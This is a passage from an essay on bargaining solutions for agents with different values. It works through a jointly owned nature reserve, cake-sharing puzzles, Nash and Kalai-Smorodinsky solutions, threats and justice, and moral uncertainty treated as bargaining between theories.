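Better weights would have solved Ana and Ben's problem, since any r between 1/3 and 5/2 leads to a plan that both prefer to no deal. But suitable weights don't always exist, as Oesterheld's full cake example shows. It has three agents. The first owns one cake of each flavour and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. The second owns three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. The third owns one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally.

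If we scale utilities so that each agent gets 1 from a cake of the flavour it likes less, and the third agent gets 1 from either flavour, they start with 3, 3 and 1. All three would do better under the division Oesterheld suggests, which gives the first agent one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, the second agent one strawberry cake and the third agent two vanilla cakes, for utilities of 5, 4 and 2. If the first agent then swapped its strawberry cake for one of the third agent's vanilla cakes, the first would get 6 and the others would lose nothing.

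As before, maximising a weighted sum leaves at least one of the three agents with no cake, so that agent loses what it had, unless two of them tie for a flavour. With weights of 2, 1 and 4, the division worth 6, 4 and 2 to the three agents has a weighted total of 24, the highest possible, but so does giving all six cakes to the third agent. Someone who maximises this sum has no reason to prefer the division that benefits everyone, so Oesterheld concludes that no weights reliably produce gains for all three.

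The difficulty comes partly from assuming that the tenth slice of cake is worth as much as the first. With diminishing returns, as in Bob's half of the Alice and Bob example, a weighted sum can divide a resource between agents without a tie. When returns don't diminish, the agents have to impose individual rationality directly on the division, because they can't build it into the weights.

### When does the deal have to be beneficial?

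Agents often agree on a rule before they know what they will have to give up under it. Oesterheld illustrates this with two agents and a machine that makes only one flavour of cake. The first agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the second likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Neither knows the flavour on the first day, but both learn it on the second. Each may then press either a button that sends itself a portion of cake or one that sends the other agent a portion 20 per cent larger. They can't communicate, but they reason so similarly that each can expect the other to adopt the same compromise.

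Suppose both flavours are equally likely and a portion is worth 2 to an agent who prefers its flavour and 1 to the other agent. The agents have three possible policies:

- **No compromise.** Both keep their own portion. The agent who prefers the flavour gets 2 and the other gets 1.
- **Equal weights fixed on the first day.** All the cake goes to the agent who prefers the flavour, who gets 1 portion from their own button and 1.2 from the other agent's, worth 2 × 2.2 = 4.4. The other agent gets nothing.
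- **New weights on the second day.** Variance normalisation now doubles the weight of the agent who likes the flavour less, so a portion counts the same for both. Each sends the larger portion to the other. The agent who prefers the flavour gets 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 and the other gets 1.2.

Each agent has an even chance of being the one who prefers the flavour, so the expected utilities on the first day are the averages:

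| Policy | Agent who prefers the flavour | Other agent | Expected utility on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed on the first day | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |
| New weights on the second day | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| No compromise | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Fixing the weights early is best for both agents in expectation, because the cake always goes to the one who enjoys it more. But on the second day, one of them gets nothing and would have been better off with no compromise. Oesterheld thinks the agents should still commit on the first day, and warns that information that would change the weights can harm them if they learn it before committing.

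Treutlein insists that the trade must be beneficial given the beliefs the players have when they decide to join. These positions are compatible. A homeowner who pays for fire insurance and never has a fire would have been richer without the policy, but still had a good reason to buy it. The cake-makers could avoid the bad result by accepting a lower average. If the agent who prefers the flavour pressed the sharing button with a probability of 5/6, the other agent would expect 1, as with no compromise, and the average on the first day would be about 1.87 instead of 2.2.

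Early commitment also helps Ana and Ben if they are uncertain about the same kind of thing. Suppose they expect exactly one offer for the land, equally likely to come from the developer or the farmer. If they agree now to apply range normalisation once the offer arrives, they get P half the time and S half the time, which is worth 4.5 to each on average. This is better than no deal, so the agreement is individually rational when they make it. But if they fix equal weights now, they get Q whichever offer comes, which is worth 8 and 5. A rule can therefore be individually rational in advance and still give both agents less than another rule would.

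However, both owners always knew whether they cared about animals or wilderness, so they can't average over their own values as if those values were unknown. The condition has to hold when the parties commit, given what they know then, including their own values.

### Five versions of no deal

In the reserve table, no deal is worth 0 to both owners because the reserve would carry on as it is. The law or the owners' past behaviour could lead to a different outcome if the talks failed.

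| What happens if talks fail | Ana | Ben | Plans that both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reserve carries on as it is | 0 | 0 | Q, R |
| The wardens already stay out (plan S), and this continues | −1 | 10 | None |
| Each owner runs half of the reserve alone | 4.5 | 4.5 | Q |
| A court gives one owner control, and Ana has a 90 per cent chance of winning | 8.9 | 0.1 | None |
| Ana forces a sale to the developer | −1 | −40 | P, Q, R |

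The status quo is easy to observe, and the parties can't manipulate it during the talks. But it may be an accident of history. In the second row, Ben already has his favourite plan, so individual rationality lets him veto every change. Ana might well object that a decision a previous owner made fifty years ago shouldn't fully protect Ben's wishes while giving hers no protection.

If the parties act alone, each gets what it can achieve with its own resources. Rawls makes a similar comparison in *A Theory of Justice* when he says that cooperation makes possible a better life for everyone than if each lived solely by their own efforts. If the value of a plan is proportional to the area it covers, as in the third row, Ana and Ben each get half the value of P and half the value of S. Plan R is then no longer acceptable to Ana, because it gives her 4 and she can get 4.5 without Ben. This baseline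 suits parties whose resources are clearly separate, but the owners of a single herd or building may have no half that either could run alone.

If the alternative is a fight, each party's no-deal utility depends on its chance of winning. Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems with all the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who would remove most wild habitats to reduce that suffering. They race to control the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on the future. Winning is worth 100 to each side and losing 0. With equal chances, each side expects 50. A compromise that keeps the species the ecologists value most and removes many of the other animals might be worth 60 to both, so both should prefer it. If the ecologists had an 80 per cent chance of winning, they would expect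 80 and should prefer the race to this compromise.

The fourth row applies this reasoning to the reserve. Ana expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 = 8.9 from going to court, more than plan Q gives her. The owners could still settle on a lottery between P and Q, but Ben could get at most about 2.3 without making Ana prefer court. Tomasik accepts this consequence, citing the political scientist James Fearon's argument that two fully informed states should always prefer negotiating to fighting, and that the agreement should roughly reflect each side's chance of victory.

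Some agents would still choose to fight. Tomasik imagines one whose utility rises with the square of the resources it controls, so a 50% chance of controlling everything is worth twice as much to it as a guaranteed half.

### No deal among three or more parties

When more than two parties negotiate, "no deal" might mean that everyone acts alone or that the others go ahead without the one who refuses. Oesterheld raises this question without settling it. If many participants share an agent's values, the others will promote those values whether or not the agent joins, so it gains little by taking part. He suggests that gains should perhaps be proportional to the resources each set of values contributes.

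Treutlein gives a three-player case where the difference matters a great deal. If everyone acts alone, they get 5, 5 and 15, because the third player benefits from what the first two do for themselves. An agreement worth 6, 6 and 17 would be better for everyone. But the first two can also pursue a goal they share, which gives them 8 each and leaves the third player with 5. They won't accept 6 when they can get 8 without the third player, and no feasible agreement gives the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15.

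Treutlein considers this a strong argument against defining no deal as everyone acting alone. He suggests using the most a player could secure if the others made the efficient agreements among themselves that were worst for that player. In this example, the third player's no-deal payoff would then be 5 instead of 15. This seems reasonable, because the 15 depended on the other two not making a deal with each other, and they had never promised not to.

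### Threats

The last row of the table differs from the others because neither owner wants the sale. Ana would lose 1 unit from it and Ben would lose 40. If the law allows either owner to force a sale, Ana can threaten to do so unless Ben accepts plan P. Measured from the sale, P is a gain of 39 for Ben, so it meets the condition of individual rationality. If Ben could threaten to lease the barns in return, and a coin toss decided which threat took effect, both owners' gains would be measured from −20.5. Every proposed plan would then count as an improvement for both owners, so the condition would rule out none of them.

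In his second paper on bargaining, from 1953, Nash made the choice of threat part of the theory. As Treutlein explains, each player first chooses what to do if the talks fail, knowing how this will affect the agreement. The threats are in equilibrium when neither player could get a better agreement by switching threats. Nash proved that such an equilibrium exists for two players and that it leads to only one no-deal outcome. He assumed that a player can never benefit from having fewer options, so gaining new ways to hurt the other player can't make a player worse off.

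Treutlein gives an example of how this can affect a bargain. Two players get 3 each if both pursue their own interests, and could get 4 each by cooperating. The second player can also take an action that would leave the first with −3 and the second with 2. The players use the Nash solution, which maximises the product of their gains over no deal. If no deal means that both act alone, they get 4 each. If it means that the second player carries out the threat, they agree on a lottery that gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75. The first player gets 5.5 more than under the threat, but less than the 3 it would have got if neither had opened negotiations.

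Treutlein has two doubts about this baseline. First, carrying out a threat hurts the person who makes it, so a threat only works if that person can commit to it in advance, which people often can't do convincingly. Second, rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion, in which case they shouldn't measure their gains from this baseline. But it is hard to tell a threat from a tough but legitimate offer, and Treutlein notes, citing Armstrong, that the distinction depends on an assumption about the default outcome.

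People with moral preferences are easy to threaten because they care about things that others can damage anywhere. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how people with different values might share the future, gives an example in which Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never been involved. The essay adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they have to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

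Asking what each party would get if the other were absent works for Alice and Bob, but it can't supply a baseline for co-owners. Without Ben, Ana could have had plan P, and without Ana, Ben could have had plan S, so each could claim 10, but no outcome gives both of them 10. It seems better to ask whether an owner would take an action even if it had no effect on the negotiations. Ana would never sell to the developer for her own sake, so the sale is a threat. If Ben runs his half of the reserve as a wilderness because he wants one, he isn't threatening anyone, even though Ana dislikes the result.

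### Advantage and justice

Even without threats, a party with money, land or good lawyers can often wait longer for a deal, and so gets better terms. Richard Braithwaite brought this problem into ethics in a 1954 lecture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, he was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical question, and he used Nash's bargaining problem to argue for a particular way of dividing things fairly.

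Braithwaite's example was about two musicians, Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter, who live within earshot of each other and want to practise in the same hour each evening. If both play at once, Luke suffers more than Matthew, who would rather they both played than neither did. Braithwaite concluded that Matthew should play on 26 evenings for every 17 on which Luke plays. Matthew gets more evenings because he minds less if they fail to agree.

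Rawls objected that this is not a conception of justice. He agreed that nobody has a reason to accept a lasting loss merely because it increases the total, which is also the complaint against normalised sums. But he thought a fair agreement needs a morally acceptable starting point, and that bargaining theory can't supply one by taking people's circumstances as given. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes his later statement that fair conditions must remove the advantages that build up in any society over time, including political power, wealth and native endowments. Rawls rejected distribution "to persons according to their threat advantage". He proposed that people choose principles as if they didn't know their own position, so that nobody could use an advantage to get better terms.

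Amartya Sen made a similar point about Nash's solution in 1970. Workers facing unemployment may accept terrible wages because they would starve without a contract. The solution may correctly predict what they will agree to, but their agreement doesn't make the outcome good.

David Gauthier defended the contractarian approach in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), aiming to show that rational people have reasons to keep moral agreements even if they start without any moral commitments. He argued that if an agreement ignores what people could have achieved without it, those who contribute most have no reason to keep it. He therefore let people bring their talents and the products of their own work to the bargain. But he excluded advantages gained by making others worse off, partly because agreements based on them are unstable. In his example, slaves agree to keep serving their masters in return for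 an end to violence, but once the violence has stopped, they no longer have a reason to serve.

Gauthier's rule would stop Ana from using the forced sale, and it answers Sen's example if the employers caused the workers' poverty. It is less convincing if nobody caused it. A person born disabled or into a drought may have little to offer, and a bargain that starts from what each party can do alone will leave that person with little. Gauthier could reply that such a person may have claims to help that don't come from a bargain between people seeking their own advantage. But then justice requires something that the theory of rational agreement doesn't provide.

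Much of the dispute comes from confusing whether a party will accept a compromise with whether the compromise is just. Whether a party will accept depends on what will happen if it refuses. Even then, a deal that would benefit both parties may fail. Tomasik reports that people become less willing to compromise on a sacred value when someone offers them money for it, although they are more open to a concession on another sacred value. Whether a compromise is just depends on whether the parties are entitled to their starting points, and on how it affects those who are not parties to it, such as the animals in the reserve and the people who live downstream in Ana and Ben's case.

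The answers can differ widely, as they do for the millionaire and the beggar. The millionaire has no reason of her own to accept an equal split, so a mediator who needs her signature can't propose one. But the beggar may have a just claim to part of her fortune. If so, a government can enforce it through taxes, which don't require her consent. Ana and Ben are closer to equals. They hold equal shares, and neither took anything from the other, so both can reasonably treat the reserve's current state as their starting point. Ana may still think the reserve contains far too much suffering, but she can accept its current state as a baseline for negotiating with Ben without accepting it as just.

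## Bargaining solutions that do not depend on the scale

Even if Ana and Ben accept the reserve's current state as their starting point, many agreements are better for both of them. Adding up utilities hasn't settled which to choose, because they disagree about the units. Some bargaining rules need no common unit. The best known, from Nash's 1950 paper setting out the bargaining problem, multiplies the agents' gains instead of adding them.

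### Multiplying the gains

The Nash solution is the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains, among those that leave nobody worse off than no deal:

(Ana's utility − her no-deal utility) × (Ben's utility − his no-deal utility)

Plan Q has a product of 8 × 5 = 40 and plan R a product of 4 × 8 = 32. Plans P and S are excluded because each leaves one owner worse off. The owners can also use a lottery that picks R with probability t and Q otherwise. Ana then gets 8 − 4t and Ben gets 5 + 3t, so the product is 40 + 4t − 12t². This is largest when t is 1/6, so the Nash solution is a lottery with a five-in-six chance of Q and a one-in-six chance of R. It gives Ana about 7.33 and Ben 5.5, for a product of about 40.33.

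If Ben doubles his column, every product doubles and the same lottery still has the largest product. If he adds 100 to all his utilities, he also adds 100 to his utility for no deal, so his gains stay the same.

The rule ranks this lottery above both plans in it, which violates the lottery axioms that Harsanyi's theorem imposes on a group. The agreement also has to be binding, since Ana will want another draw if R comes up. The owners could avoid the draw by running the reserve under Q for five years out of six and under R in the sixth, provided that the value of each plan adds up over the years.

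### Why it has to be the product

Nash justified the product by listing conditions that an agreement should meet and proving that no other rule meets them all:

- **Efficiency.** The outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
- **Scale invariance.** Rescaling an agent's utilities doesn't change the outcome.
- **Symmetry.** If the feasible gains look the same from both sides, both agents gain the same.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing options doesn't change the outcome, as long as the chosen outcome is still available and no deal stays the same. (Social choice theorists use this name for a different condition.)

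The reserve case shows how the proof works. Scale invariance lets us divide Ana's utilities by 7.33 and Ben's by 5.5, so that the lottery above gives each of them 1. On these scales, P is worth 1.36 to Ana and −0.18 to Ben, Q is worth 1.09 and 0.91, R is worth 0.55 and 1.45, and S is worth −0.14 and 1.82. No option gives them more than 2 in total.

In a hypothetical larger problem, the owners can divide a total of 2 however they like. This problem is the same for both owners, so by symmetry and efficiency each must get 1. The real problem offers fewer outcomes but still includes the one that gives each owner 1, so by independence they must choose it there too. Converting back to the original units gives 7.33 and 5.5.

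The last step is the most open to question. In the imaginary problem, either owner could get as much as 2. In the real one, Ana can get at most 9.67 (1.32 on the new scale) without leaving Ben worse off than with no deal, while Ben's equivalent maximum is 9.6 (1.75). The Nash solution gives Ana 76 per cent of her largest possible gain and Ben only 57 per cent of his. Ben could reasonably object that an equal split in an imaginary problem, where both owners had the same maximum, doesn't settle what is fair in the real one.

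With more than two agents, multilateral stability can replace independence. The economist Terje Lensberg proposed this condition, and Treutlein prefers it. It requires that if some agents keep what the agreement gives them and the others renegotiate among themselves, the others reach the same result as before. The Nash solution meets this condition because it maximises the product of all agents' gains. If the renegotiating agents could increase the product of their own gains while everyone else's gains stayed the same, the whole product would increase too, so it couldn't have been at its maximum. Lensberg proved that this condition, combined with efficiency, scale invariance and symmetry between agents, again leaves only the Nash solution. Multilateral stability is attractive for a group that expects some members to reopen the agreement later.

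### The weights come out at the end

Like every point on the frontier, the Nash solution maximises some weighted sum of the agents' utilities. Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, explains how to recover each agent's weight from an outcome. For the Nash solution, each agent's weight is 1 divided by its gain. The weights here are 1/7.33 for Ana and 1/5.5 for Ben, so r is 7.33/5.5, or 4/3. If Ben doubles his column, his gain becomes 11 and r becomes 2/3, but the outcome does not change.

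Using these weights amounts to comparing percentage changes in each owner's gain. Moving from the Nash solution to R would lower Ana's gain by 45 per cent and raise Ben's by 45 per cent. Moving to P would raise Ana's by 36 per cent and lower Ben's by more than 100 per cent. No feasible move from the Nash solution raises one owner's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's.

One could call this a normalisation too, since it sets each agent's gain from the agreement at 1, but nobody can calculate the scale before knowing the agreement. The mediator who counted the step from no deal to Q equally for both owners got r = 8/5, which made R the winner. If the mediator had used R instead of Q to set the scale, r would have been 1/2 and Q would have won. The Nash solution is the only outcome that is still among the best after the mediator has set the scale so that both owners gain equally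 from it.

Treutlein applies the rule to Alice and Bob, who have 10 and 5 units to spend. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals. This gives Alice a utility of 11.31 and Bob 3.84, compared with 10 and 3.16 without a deal. The implied weight on Bob's utility is about 1.92.

The Nash solution also changes gradually when the feasible outcomes or the no-deal outcome change slightly. A small correction to Ben's utility for Q can change which plan maximises a weighted sum, but it only slightly changes the odds in the Nash lottery, so minor measurement errors matter less.

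### Equal fractions of the largest possible gain

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule that addresses Ben's complaint. It picks the efficient outcome at which every agent gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Ana's largest possible gain is 9.67 and Ben's is 9.6. A lottery with a 58 per cent chance of Q and a 42 per cent chance of R gives Ana about 6.31 and Ben about 6.27, which is 65 per cent of each agent's largest possible gain.

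This rule normalises utilities by putting each agent's no-deal outcome at 0 and its best acceptable outcome at 1, the scale Pivato used for his version of relative utilitarianism. Adding the scaled numbers, as Pivato did, gives plan Q, while equalising them, as Kalai and Smorodinsky do, gives a lottery that is much better for Ben. So the choice of scale is separate from the choice of what to do with the scaled numbers. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is easier to discuss than a sum because the normalised number is what the owners share equally.

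The result depends on which outcomes count towards each agent's maximum. Treutlein's definition uses the best outcome an agent could get, even if the other would never accept it. For Ana and Ben, this makes both maximums 10 and changes the result only slightly, to 6.29 each. But suppose Ana thinks of a plan worth 11 to her and −40 to Ben. Her maximum would rise to 11, and she would get 6.63 instead of 6.29 because of a plan Ben would never accept. Counting only outcomes that both agents would accept prevents this.

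### What should a new plan change?

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Suppose new options let Ana do at least as well as before at every level of utility for Ben, while his largest possible gain stays the same. Monotonicity then requires that Ana not end up with less.

The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose an ecologist suggests a plan T, worth 6 to Ana and 7 to Ben. Both owners prefer T to some of the lotteries between Q and R, and it changes neither owner's largest possible gain. The Nash solution moves to a lottery with a three-in-four chance of T and a one-in-four chance of Q, worth 6.5 to each owner. Ana loses 0.83 because the ecologist found a better compromise. If she expected this, she might prefer that the owners not consult the ecologist. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, both owners gain from the new plan, and Ana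 ends up with 6.52 and Ben with 6.48.

But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on options that nobody will choose. Suppose a new law requires wardens in every reserve and so rules out plan S. The owners weren't going to choose S, and the Nash solution stays the same. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, however, Ben's largest possible gain falls from 9.6 to 8, and his gain from the compromise falls from 6.27 to 5.77.

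No rule satisfies both independence and monotonicity while keeping the other conditions. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, considers rules that are scale-invariant, symmetric and weakly efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for everyone. Among these, only the Nash solution satisfies independence and only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies monotonicity.

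The case for independence is weaker than its name suggests. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite Luce and Raiffa's objection that the best result an agent could have got affects its level of aspiration, and so might reasonably affect the agreement. Ben can say that losing S reduces what he might have hoped for. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a weaker condition compelling, that an option should make no difference if another on the list is better for someone and worse for nobody. Both solutions meet this condition as long as the outcome without a deal stays the same, so neither changes when the developer's letter arrives.

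Monotonicity seems more important when the parties have to look for options together, because it ensures that neither loses when they find a better compromise. Independence matters more when they could spend time and money arguing about which extreme plans are possible. Ana and Ben have four well-understood plans, so neither reason is decisive for them.

### Equal gains and the need for a common unit

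Ehud Kalai characterised another family of rules in 1977, the simplest of which is the equal-gains rule that Oesterheld considers. This rule satisfies independence and monotonicity but not scale invariance, which is why Ben loses by doubling his column.

The table compares the three rules. Each entry gives Ana's utility and then Ben's, in the original units.

| What changes | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
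|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.33, 5.50 | 6.31, 6.27 | 6.29, 6.29 |
| Ben doubles his column | 7.33, 5.50 | 6.31, 6.27 | 8.29, 4.14 |
| Plan T joins the list | 6.50, 6.50 | 6.52, 6.48 | 6.50, 6.50 |
| A law rules out plan S | 7.33, 5.50 | 6.97, 5.77 | 6.29, 6.29 |
| No deal is worth 7 to Ana | 8.33, 4.00 | 8.55, 3.35 | 9.00, 2.00 |

Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended the idea to groups in which any subset of members can cooperate. Members of a coalition get equal compensation for cooperating, measured in utilities that have already been made comparable between people. Samet and Kalai showed that only rules of this kind are monotonic, given some weak further conditions.

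This is a good argument for equal gains when the parties have a common unit, for example two companies that share a profit and care only about money. For Ana and Ben, equal gains nearly matches the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in the first row of the table only because their largest possible gains happen to be almost the same in those units.

### Neutral between units, not between bargainers

Scale invariance rules out one source of bias, but the Nash solution still depends on what each agent stands to gain. Suppose the existing management already helped the animals so much that failing to reach a deal was worth 7 to Ana and still 0 to Ben. The product of their gains is then largest under a lottery with a five-in-six chance of Q and a one-in-six chance of P, which gives Ana 8.33 and Ben 4. Ana gains only 1.33, so each unit of her utility counts for more, and Ben's implied weight drops from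 4/3 to 1/3.

The other two rules favour Ana even more (last row of the table). All three rules start from the no-deal outcome, so they preserve any advantage one side has there. Someone who thinks Ana is not entitled to her advantage has to challenge the use of that outcome as the baseline, because no way of dividing the gains will remove it.

The rule also gives less to an agent who is easily satisfied. Suppose Ben liked the mixed plans better and valued Q at 7 and R at 9. The Nash solution would then be plan Q for certain, and Ben would lose his one-in-six chance of R. This may be efficient, but it gives him a reason to appear harder to please. If Ben, with his original utilities, falsely claims that Q is worth only 3 to him, the owners get a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of R. That lottery is actually worth 7.1 to him, compared with 5.5 if he tells the truth.

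### Two agents with the same values

Treutlein raises a different fairness problem, using an example in which two of three players have identical utility functions. Without a deal, these two have 2 units of utility each and the third has 1. Cooperation produces one more unit to share between the two sets of values. Giving it all to the shared values would bring each of the first two players to 3, while giving it all to the third player's values would bring the third to 2.

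The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives everyone half of their largest possible gain, so the players end up with 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5. Treutlein thinks this is wrong, because two people have received only half of the surplus between them, whereas three people with three different goals would have got a third each. The Nash solution maximises the first player's gain times the second's times the third's. If the shared values get a fraction x of the surplus, this is x² × (1 − x), which is largest when x is 2/3. The players end up with about 2.67, 2.67 and 1.33. (Treutlein prints 2.3 for the third player, but that is more than the player could get from the whole surplus.)

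Treutlein's judgement is convincing if each person is entitled to a share, but less so if entitlement depends on something else, such as land or money. Suppose Ana gives a friend who shares her values a seat at the negotiations. The Nash solution now counts Ana's gain twice and moves to plan Q, so she gets 8 instead of 7.33, although nobody has contributed anything new. Likewise, two players with identical values would lose by appointing a single negotiator.

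An asymmetric version of the Nash solution can fix this. It raises each gain to a power, and an agent with a larger exponent has more influence:

(Ana's gain)^α × (Ben's gain)^β

If Ana has to split her exponent with her friend, each gets α/2, and their factors multiply to give what she had before. The exponents can stand for shares of ownership, numbers of members or money contributed. They don't depend on anyone's units of utility, but the parties have to agree on them. The bargaining conditions don't determine the exponents unless they include symmetry, which makes them equal.

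### What happens if they take turns making offers

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) describes two ways to reach a solution. One starts from general conditions, as above. The other models the negotiation itself as a game and asks how rational players would behave. The most common model of the second type is Ariel Rubinstein's from 1982, in which the players take turns making offers that the other can accept or reject.

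In one version, every rejection carries a small risk, say 10 per cent, that the talks end without a deal. Ana offers Ben just enough to make him accept, which is 90 per cent of what he would get under his own offer. Ben likewise offers Ana 90 per cent of what she would get under hers. Only one pair of offers on the Pareto frontier meets both conditions. Ana offers a lottery worth 7.72 to herself and 5.21 to Ben, and Ben offers one worth 6.95 to Ana and 5.79 to himself. The other player accepts the first offer at once, so whoever goes first has a small advantage.

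Both offers have the same product of gains, about 40.2, because going from Ana's offer to Ben's multiplies her gain by 0.9 and divides his by 0.9. As the risk shrinks, the two products remain equal and the offers move towards each other along the frontier, converging on the point where the product is largest. At a risk of 1 per cent, Ana's offer gives her 7.37 and Ben 5.47, while Ben's offer gives her 7.30 and him 5.53. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky proved in 1986 that the limit is the Nash solution.

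The model explains why the Nash solution involves a product, without assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also explains where unequal bargaining power might come from. In the version where delay itself makes an agreement worth less, the less patient player is in a weaker position. But the model describes what self-interested negotiators will agree to, so Sen's objection still applies, because Ana has been given a reason to expect the Nash solution but not to think it fair.

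Treutlein uses this support for a different purpose, which is to help agents who cannot communicate guess which compromise the others will pick. They need a solution that stands out, and he thinks the Nash solution is a good candidate because it is simple and follows from several sets of conditions and several models of negotiation. The conditions for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution become more contrived with more than two players, and fewer models support it. He also found more than ten times as many papers in literature searches for the Nash solution as for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, though he admits that the Nash solution benefited from coming first and from Nash's fame. Popularity is useful evidence when agents only need to coordinate, but Ana and Ben can talk, so they can ask for better reasons.

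### Moral theories as bargainers

Nick Bostrom and others have suggested that a person who is unsure about morality should imagine a parliament where delegates for each moral theory bargain and vote. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt made the bargaining part precise by treating each theory as a player whose exponent in the asymmetric Nash solution is the person's credence in that theory. Splitting a theory into two identical copies makes no difference, because the copies' exponents add up to the original credence.

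If there are two theories and only two options, and failing to reach a deal gives each theory its worst result, the person should use a lottery that picks the option each theory ranks highest with a probability equal to her credence in that theory. With three or more options, the rule tends to find a compromise. Suppose each theory's top option scores 1 on that theory and 0 on the other, and a third option scores 0.7 on both. The rule then picks the third option whenever her credence in the first theory is between 30 and 70 per cent. For someone torn between Ana's and Ben's views, the rule picks plan Q if her credence in Ana's view is between about 55 and 83 per cent.

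When the bargaining is between theories that one person has some credence in, there is no obvious outcome to treat as no deal, because no theory can leave the negotiation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several substitutes: the worst available result for each theory, a lottery that picks each theory's favourite with a probability equal to the credence in it, or doing nothing. They don't settle on one, and the choice can undo the advantages of the rule. For example, a person with equal credence in Ana's and Ben's views might measure gains from each view's worst option. If the developer's offer is among her options, her baseline is −1 for Ana's view and −40 for Ben's. Plan P then has the largest product of gains, just as it came out ahead under range normalisation when the sale was included.

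Someone who favours a bargaining solution can avoid the problem of unwanted options by using only the worst options on the Pareto frontier. But as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, someone who normalises can do the same by measuring the range or variance only along the frontier. They consider the two approaches about equally good at handling unwanted options.

#### One decision at a time, or all together?

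The result can also depend on how the person divides up her decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. She has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours donating to reduce extinction risk. The common-sense theory strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

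| Combination | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, and no deal means each theory's worst result, she tosses a coin for each decision. The four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected utility is 0 on both theories. If she bargains over both decisions together, each theory concedes the decision that matters less on that theory. She lets the two people die and donates to reducing extinction risk, which has a utility of 9 on both theories.

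Bargaining over everything at once is clearly better here, but nobody can consider every decision of a lifetime together, and bargaining over fewer requires an arbitrary choice of which to include. If the value of each decision doesn't depend on the others, a weighted sum with fixed weights avoids this problem, because it gives the same answer whether Jenny makes her two choices separately or together. Narrow normalisation loses this advantage, since each choice would then be a tie.

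This is a smaller problem for real negotiators, who often make progress by linking issues. Ana and Ben could add the opening hours and the footpaths to their talks if Ana cares more about one and Ben cares more about the other. They still have to decide when to stop adding issues, but they can reach an agreement now and change it later if both benefit.

#### Safe compromises and coin tosses

Maximising the product of gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. The logarithm rises more slowly as a gain gets larger, so extra gains count for less when they go to a theory that has already gained a lot. This makes the rule cautious about which theory is correct. If two theories each have a credence of one half, an option that gives each an expected gain of 1.5 has a product of 2.25, while one that gives them 2 and 1 has a product of 2. The rule therefore favours the first option,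 whereas a plain sum ranks the two equally.

At first, this seems to support donors who split their money between causes when they are unsure which matters more. Suppose James is unsure between a theory that favours fighting poverty and one that favours helping animals, and on each theory every extra euro for its cause is worth the same as the last. If he maximises a weighted sum of the two theories' utilities, he gives everything to one cause unless the two tie exactly. If he uses the Nash solution and treats each theory's worst result as what it gets without a deal, he splits the money in proportion to his credences.

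But under this rule, a lottery that gives all the money to one cause, with the same proportions as probabilities, is just as good as the split, because each theory's expected utility is the same either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would accept such a lottery, and they count this against the Nash approach. They seem right about James, who probably wants some money to reach each cause, while the rule depends only on expected utility. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, have since developed a different bargaining approach to support such proportional splits.

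#### Can a tiny credence still decide?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the Nash approach somewhat more resistant than a weighted sum to fanaticism, in which a theory with very low credence determines a decision because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. Multiplying such a theory's utilities by a billion does not change the Nash solution. But a theory with 1 per cent credence can still determine the choice. Suppose that, under the theory with the other 99 per cent, the best option is 201 units better than no deal and the alternative is 200 units better than no deal. Under the 1 per cent theory, the alternative is 1 unit better than no deal and the first option is no better than no deal. The Nash solution is then the alternative.

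This result is reasonable if the theories could really fail to reach a deal, because the first theory gives up less than half a per cent of its gain and the other would otherwise get nothing. But if the possibility of no deal is only assumed to make the calculation work, the 200 units come from an arbitrary choice, and the person has less reason to follow the result.

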